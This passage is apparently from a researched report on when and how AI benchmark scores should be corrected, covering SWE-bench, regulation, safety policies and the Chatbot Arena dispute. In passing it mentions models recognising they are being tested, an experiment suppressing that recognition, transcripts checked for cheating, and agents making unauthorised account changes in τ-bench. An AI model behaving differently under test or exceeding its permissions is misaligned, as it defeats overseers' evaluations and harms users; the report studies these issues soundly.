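The evidence that OpenAI was not trying to discredit open-source rivals is stronger. OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified itself, so the audit exposed faults in its own work. OpenAI also says that it first noticed contamination in its own models, and its main example is GPT-5.2. When it looked for leaks elsewhere, it tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but no open-source model, which a company trying to discredit open-source rivals would have had good reason to include. In July OpenAI also withdrew its support for SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark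 it had just encouraged everyone to compete on.

Outsiders have also found that SWE-bench scores are poor evidence of coding ability. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compares the automated grader's decisions with those of people who maintain software projects. The maintainers would have accepted only 68% of the original human fixes, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. A model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were about 24 percentage points lower than the automated grader's. METR also found that the maintainers' scores rose more slowly, by 9.6 percentage points a year less than the grader's, but considers that result much less certain.

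METR's result supports OpenAI's decision, but for a different reason from the one OpenAI emphasised. OpenAI mostly found tests that rejected good patches, while METR found that many passing patches weren't good enough to use. The decision to drop SWE-Bench Pro has other outside support, since Artificial Analysis had dropped it before OpenAI did. OpenAI may still have had a commercial motive, and it retracted its recommendation in the same week that it released a new model. But its criticism can be correct whatever the motive, and other people can check the broken tests for themselves.

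### The case for changing slowly

A PhD student in Hardy's study valued benchmarks because "the whole community knows you measure the same thing". Each revision weakens that comparability, especially for withdrawn models, which nobody can retest. Frequent revisions can also confuse readers, as METR's did while only some models had new scores. They could let a developer choose the version on which its model looks best. If the old ranking was already right, the revision has disrupted the record for little benefit.

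Keeping the same items doesn't keep scores comparable once the answers have leaked. Publishers can test some models on both versions of a benchmark, as METR did, to show how the two scales relate. The need for comparability is a good reason to keep publishing the old score beside the new one, but a weak reason to refuse the new one.

OpenAI used more than 7,300 individual expert reviews to create SWE-bench Verified and later audit it and SWE-Bench Pro. Few academic teams could afford that many reviews. OpenAI now recommends neither benchmark.

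Running the models again is also expensive, because it takes staff time as well as computing. Before CAIS could rely on its SWE-Bench Pro scores, it had to fix faults in the software that ran the test and check that it could reproduce OpenAI's result for GPT-5.4. Rerunning other benchmarks can be even harder. Eriksson and colleagues cite a study in which only four of 24 language-model benchmarks came with scripts for replicating their results.

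Some of these costs are falling. OpenAI says that AI models can now find faults that were previously too expensive to look for, and the earlier audit of 50 bioinformatics tasks for less than $15 supports this. Evaluators can also save money by regrading stored answers or re-running only the items that changed. Difficult cases still need human experts, since OpenAI's engineers and its AI-assisted review disagreed about how many tasks were broken. Cheap audits may also give maintainers more work, because somebody has to check the faults they report. But a maintainer who can't afford repairs can still put a warning on the benchmark's page for almost nothing.

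**Disputed concepts.** Correcting a safety benchmark is harder when experts disagree about what is safe, as P2's clinicians did. New labels may only replace one group's judgement with another's. A company that relabels a benchmark may also choose a definition of "safe" that suits its products. Keeping the old labels at least avoids changing the definition without anyone noticing.

This argument doesn't justify keeping faults that have nothing to do with values. When a model misunderstands a slang word and passes a safety item by accident, people with very different views on safety can agree that the item is broken. When people do disagree about values, the right update depends on what the disagreement means. P1 thought a valid benchmark requires raters to agree, which suggests training raters better or removing the disputed items. P5 wanted benchmarks to represent a wider range of views,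 which suggests keeping those items and publishing how different groups rated them. Until developers settle this, it makes more sense to publish results under both definitions than to declare that a new score has replaced the old one.

**New standards can also fail.** OpenAI retracted its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after 135 days. A team that promptly followed the advice had to set up a new test, run its models on it and explain the new scores to readers, only to face the same problem again. Ignoring the advice would have avoided all that work. If replacements often fail this quickly, waiting a year before switching is a sensible policy.

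The problems with SWE-Bench Pro could have been found sooner, though. When OpenAI recommended the benchmark in February, it called Pro "not perfect" and had checked it for leaks. But it published no audit of Pro's tests until July, even though badly written tests were one of its reasons for abandoning Verified. The day after the recommendation, an independent auditor who had examined 100 random Pro tasks urged people not to switch, mainly because the tests were too lenient. A similar check before the recommendation might have prevented the episode.

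SWE-bench Verified is still faulty even though its replacement failed too. Developers can stop relying on a faulty benchmark before they have a better one, as OpenAI did in July when it named no successor to Pro. Readers then lose a familiar number for a time, which is a real loss for anyone following progress in coding. There is still reason to wait before adopting a replacement, but that doesn't justify quoting the old scores without a warning.

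## The rules and institutions that prompt or delay re-evaluation

Adding a warning to an old score takes almost no effort, but few institutions require it. Most official guidance is for people about to run a test. The EU's rules come closest to making developers re-examine old results, but only for serious risks.

### Official guidance on running tests

NIST released its draft guidance on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guidance is voluntary. In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its own guidance on NIST's document and still linked to the initial draft.

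The draft's most important advice for old scores is about what to publish. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes a recommendation to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". The draft also lists the release of transcripts, the full records of what a model did, as an emerging practice. But an evaluator can follow the recommendation and still decide not to publish item-level results. If someone then finds broken items, outsiders can't correct the score.

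Princeton researchers tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs, partly to find out whether agents can tell when they will fail. One of the benchmarks, a simulated customer-service test called τ-bench, had some wrong answers in its key. When the researchers used only tasks without known grading errors, nearly every agent predicted its own success more accurately.

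Suppose an agent solves 90 of 100 tasks and is 90% confident on each, so its confidence matches its accuracy. If the answer key wrongly marks ten of the solved tasks as failed, measured accuracy drops to 80% and the agent looks overconfident by ten points. Someone who only wants to rank agents by accuracy might leave such a score alone, but any claim about overconfidence needs correcting. The researchers asked NIST to warn evaluators about this. NIST doesn't plan to publish the comments it received, so it may be hard to tell which objections led to changes in a final version.

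An instruction in the international network's guidance comes closer to a trigger for re-evaluation. Evaluators who find problems should document them and "assess whether they warrant re-running affected portions of the evaluation". This instruction is in a section on debugging, which the guidance treats as part of running the test. The guidance sets no threshold for how large an error warrants a new run and gives no instructions for a fault found a year after publication. It also leaves out tests of safeguards and of propensities (how likely a model is to behave in a certain way), which excludes many of the safety benchmarks whose scores are hardest to interpret.

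The evaluator pays for any new run. The network acknowledges that outside evaluators are often short of money and leaves open which of its recommendations they should follow first. Some of its advice also makes small changes in a score harder to detect. To stop evaluators from tuning their prompts to the questions that produce the final score, the network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and only 20–30% for the final test. On GPQA Diamond, that would leave 40 to 59 questions, and a score of 77% would have a standard error of about six points, compared with three for the whole test. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and the loss of precision would matter much less on a benchmark with thousands of items.

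### What the EU expects after a model's release

Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks. A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply, but the duties themselves are binding.

Signatories to the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), accept that they will often have to use "at least the state of the art", though a less advanced method is enough if it can conclusively rule out the risk. The chapter also describes evaluation as "integral along the entire model lifecycle", so a method that was the best available at a model's release may not be good enough two years later.

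Summaries of the code give a narrower impression. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says developers must go through the full risk process before major deployment decisions, such as releasing a new model or significantly updating an old one. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* on artificialintelligenceact.eu says developers must submit a report before release and keep it "updated as risks evolve". A better test doesn't make a model more dangerous, so a reader could conclude that a change of method never triggers an update.

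The full code does cover changes of method. Developers must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the risk has been materially undermined. The code's examples include a material improvement in evaluation methods, and developments that cast doubt on whether earlier test results carry over to real use. If a developer judged a model safe because it failed every task in a cyberattack test, and an audit then found that the grader had rejected working attacks, the developer would have to reconsider that judgement, even if the model hadn't changed.

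The word "materially" leaves the developer considerable discretion. A new grader that moves a rate of harmful replies from 2% to 3% might not count. The developer makes the first judgement and pays for the new assessment. The report goes to the European Commission's AI Office, and the code doesn't require developers to publish it in full. A developer could therefore correct its assessment for the regulator and leave the old figure in the public documentation. These rules don't cover scores unrelated to systemic risk, such as most results on SWE-bench Verified.

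### How much retesting a regulator can demand

EU law also limits what the regulator may ask for. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, explain that a requirement must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Several of them work for the AI Office, although they write in a personal capacity. The article discusses choosing evaluations, not correcting old ones, but the same principle would apply if the AI Office asked a developer to retest a model.

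An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk in question. It should concern that risk, resemble real conditions, detect meaningful differences between models and follow sound measurement practice. A saturated benchmark is poor at detecting differences between models, and one with many broken items falls short of sound measurement practice.

An evaluation is necessary if no other evaluation would be at least as informative and less burdensome. For an old result, regrading saved answers will often be less burdensome than a new run. If it would also reveal as much, the regulator would have difficulty justifying the new run. The regulator would have a better case if the harness had changed, because regrading can't account for that.

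The last condition is that the burden must not clearly outweigh the benefit. Mougan and colleagues illustrate the choice with three tests of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software:

| Test | What the model must do | Burden |
|---|---|---|
| HonestCyberEval | Exploit planted weaknesses after being shown the relevant code | Low |
| BountyBench | Carry out a wider range of tasks in conditions closer to an expert's work | Higher, with several systems to set up |
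| CyberGym | Find and exploit weaknesses in a larger and more varied collection | Apparently the highest |

A regulator could begin with the test that takes the fewest resources to run, in which the model is shown the relevant code. A model that clearly fails this test is unlikely to succeed without the code, so testing can stop there. A model that succeeds would move on to one of the harder tests, because success on a task that was made easy is only a weak sign of danger.

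Screening models with a cheap test first saves money but depends heavily on that test being sound. If its grader rejects working attacks, a dangerous model can fail and never reach the harder tests. Such a fault is therefore a stronger reason to reopen old assessments when it occurs in the first test than in the last, because evaluators can compare the last test's results with others.

Proportionality could also delay re-evaluation. How burdensome a test is depends partly on the company's size, and Mougan and colleagues admit that there is no agreed way to measure how much information an evaluation provides. A developer that wants to avoid a new test can argue that the benefit is too small, and the regulator has no standard calculation to use in reply. But EU law also includes a precautionary principle, which Mougan and colleagues argue gives considerable weight to continuing to test until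 evaluators are confident enough in their estimate of the risk.

### Developers' own policies

Developers' voluntary safety policies have mostly linked new assessments to changes in the model or its use. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 covers new frontier models and significant changes to how people can use an existing one, such as the release of its weights. Google DeepMind's first *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set a goal of new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Effective compute combines computing power with gains in efficiency.

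Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of October 2024 made some allowance for better methods. It required a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had built up. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since rewritten their policies.

With a time limit, nobody has to prove that an improvement in testing is large enough to matter. But a breakthrough in the first month could go unused for five more months. The limit was also meant for gradual progress in drawing out a model's abilities, whereas a mistake in a grader needs attention when someone finds it.

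METR and Epoch AI have revised results publicly by giving old and new estimates for the same models and explaining the change. Safety assessments can be harder to revise this way because outsiders often lack the necessary access. For instance, Anthropic ran an experiment that suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's recognition that it was being tested. Repeating it on an older Claude model could show whether that model's good results depended on such recognition, but only Anthropic can do this because it hasn't released the weights.

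Developers publish most safety results in a system card, a document that accompanies a particular release. By the time a better method appears, the company is usually selling a newer model and has little commercial reason to update the old card, even though the old model may still have users.

### Version numbers and retirement notices

Li and colleagues point out that benchmarks have no system comparable to the version numbers of software libraries and the warnings maintainers give before withdrawing a feature. Researchers keep citing a benchmark and reusing its data after the conditions under which it was validated have changed.

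Some evaluators have begun to do better. Epoch AI labelled SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and kept a separate page for the old version of FrontierMath. The international network recommends semantic versioning, a software convention in which each version has three numbers, as in 1.0.0. The first number changes after a significant redesign, the second after additions or adjustments, and the third after a bug fix.

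Version numbers don't indicate whether scores from two versions of a benchmark are comparable. A bug fix changes only the last number, but fixing a grader can change scores greatly, as it may have done on CORE-Bench. Adding a few easy items would change the second number but might barely affect scores. Reporting scores for a few models on both versions would show how much the revision affected them.

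Even a grade given in words should be reported with the benchmark's version, because the grade can depend on the reference used for comparison. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, is an example. Its first full version, released in December 2024, tests how often a system gives unacceptable replies to prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm. Most of its grades, which run from Poor to Excellent, depend on a comparison with a reference based on openly available models. A system is Good if it gives between 0.5 and 1.5 times as many unacceptable replies as the reference, and Fair if it gives more than 1.5 but no more than 3 times as many.

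A system that gives bad replies to 3% of prompts, when the reference rate is 4%, has a ratio of 0.75 and earns a Good. If a later version of the benchmark used safer reference models with a rate of 1.5%, the ratio would be 2 and the same system would earn only a Fair, even though neither the system nor the old measurement was faulty. A buyer comparing the system with current alternatives needs the new grade, while a researcher studying what was normal in 2024 needs the old one. If MLCommons has kept the system's old rate of bad replies, and the prompts and grader are unchanged, it can calculate the new grade without testing the system again.

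Someone must also have the authority to issue a retirement notice. OpenAI could withdraw its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, but the benchmark belongs to Scale AI, and other developers remained free to quote its scores.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena has no fixed questions or answer key. A user types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Because models face different opponents, the operators can't simply compare how often each one wins. They use the Bradley–Terry formula to estimate a strength, θ, for each model from all the votes:

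P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

In 2025 *The Leaderboard Illusion* accused the operators of giving a few large developers an unfair advantage. Researchers at Cohere, whose own models compete on the leaderboard, led the study, with co-authors at Princeton, Stanford and other institutions. The study began in November 2024, when the team noticed that users were seeing Cohere's open model Aya Expanse less often than commercial rivals and asked the operators why. In the discussions that followed, the team learned that some developers could test several versions of a model in private.

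In December, the operators published a policy that promised consistent sampling, which determines how often each model appears. The team believes its questions helped prompt the policy. It still saw differences, so it collected data on about two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It also submitted private variants to measure the advantage of doing so.

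The most serious charge was about private testing. In one month before Llama 4's release, Meta had 27 private variants on the leaderboard. Developers with this access could publish their best result and withdraw the others. The study also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard was the one the public could use.

Another charge was that the large developers received most of the data. Companies that don't release their models' weights received 61.4% of it, and Google and OpenAI each received about 20%. The prompts are valuable because developers can train on them. When the team raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. ArenaHard is a separate test built from similar prompts, so the result doesn't show how far a model would climb on the live leaderboard. The team considers its estimate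 conservative because some developers also have private data from their own users.

The study also found that 205 of the 243 models had disappeared without an announcement, while the official list of retired models had only 47 names. Of the models silently removed, 64% were open. Removals can affect ratings as well as access to data. The Bradley–Terry formula uses shared opponents to compare models that never faced each other, and it assumes each model's strength stays the same. If a model leaves before newer rivals arrive, or users start asking different kinds of questions, its old votes become a poor guide to how it would do now.

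The operators rejected much of this. They said that they had published information about pre-release testing since March 2024 and that any developer could take part, and they disputed the team's simulations of the advantage from private testing. They also put the share of votes for open models at about 41%, compared with the study's figure of about 9% for fully open-source models. Much of the disagreement over vote share was about definitions. The study counts models with public weights (29.7%) separately from fully open-source ones (8.9%), and together they make up nearly 39%.

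The team recommended five changes: publish every score permanently, limit private variants, remove open and closed models at equal rates, sample models more fairly, and list every removal. The operators were open to changing the sampling and said they would develop a new method. They refused to publish scores for unreleased models, saying the public couldn't try those models and check the scores.

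That is a reasonable objection to putting unreleased models in a public ranking, but it doesn't address the complaint about selection. Readers only need to know how many variants were tested to see that the winner's score is probably too high; they don't need to use the 26 rejected ones. The team suggested limiting developers to, for example, three variants at a time. If the variants are equally good, that would reduce the expected excess from about two standard errors to about 0.85. The operators could publish the number of variants each developer tested without revealing anything about unreleased models.

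The five recommendations concern future practice, and none involves recalculating old ratings. Anyone with the full record of saved votes could do some of that work, by fitting the formula again over a shorter period or leaving out models that had too few opponents in common. But new calculations can't supply votes between models that users never saw together. Correcting for private testing would require the votes on the rejected variants, or at least a count of them, and only the operators have both.

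### Conferences and published refutations

Conferences have the most influence over a benchmark before they accept its paper. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, opened a datasets and benchmarks track in 2021 and for several years asked authors to submit a hosting and maintenance plan. A plan is useful, but authors get their publication before any maintenance is due, and a conference can do little if they later stop answering error reports.

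The main conferences have had no obvious place for refutations. In 2025 Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues proposed a separate "refutations and critiques" track for reviewed papers that challenge earlier research. Researchers would get a recognised publication for re-scoring an old benchmark, which could encourage such work in a field that rewards new methods and record scores. The track might also attract attacks on famous papers over trivial mistakes. Reviewers could discourage this by asking which published conclusion changes once the mistake is corrected.

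A paper stays in circulation after its refutation is published. Readers who find the original first will see its scores without the correction unless the conference links the two papers.

### Records that make old results reusable

Researchers who want to correct old scores first have to find them and work out what they mean. For example, GPT-5's reported score of 99.4% on "MATH" came from Artificial Analysis's run of MATH-500, a smaller set of problems. Someone who compared it with another model's score on the full benchmark could mistake a difference in questions for a difference between models.

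The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study evaluation, is trying to bring such results together. AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes its project Every Eval Ever as a standard format and a growing dataset of results. A common format saves researchers from writing new software for every developer's files. How far they can re-evaluate an old score depends on how much the original evaluator put in the record:

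| What the evaluator kept | What others can do without running the model |
|---|---|
| The average score | Estimate a range for the corrected score |
| A pass or fail for each item | Remove broken items and compare models item by item |
| The full answers | Apply a new answer key or grader |
| Transcripts of every attempt | Look for cheating or measure another kind of behaviour |

Re-evaluating past scores without repeating every attempt can save a lot of money. If 20 models have each made five attempts at every task in a 500-task benchmark, repeating all 50,000 attempts at a dollar each would cost $50,000. If the answers were saved and an AI judge can grade each one for a cent, regrading them all would cost $500. Removing broken tasks costs almost nothing once somebody has identified them. If the maintainers reword 30% of the tasks, only 15,000 attempts need repeating, at a cost of $15,000.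 These prices are invented, but an attempt at a long agent task can cost far more than a dollar, which makes saved transcripts more valuable.

Researchers can also use transcripts to study questions that nobody asked when the test was run. The Princeton University team used an AI model to search its τ-bench transcripts for broken rules, such as unauthorised changes to an account. The most common violation across all the models was incorrect charges and refunds, which the final accuracy scores did not show.

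Evaluators need to keep these records carefully for them to be usable. The international network tells evaluators to keep the AI judge's logs as well as the tested model's, to record the exact version of the code, and to label each run as debugging, development or final. Without the labels, a researcher might later regrade a trial run that the evaluator never meant to report.

Publishing complete transcripts risks contamination, because they usually contain the questions and often correct solutions. A maintainer can instead publish only the pass or fail results under anonymous item numbers and give the full transcripts to researchers who agree not to share them. The published results are enough to remove broken items and recalculate the scores. This arrangement keeps the questions private, but somebody has to store the transcripts for years and decide who may see them.
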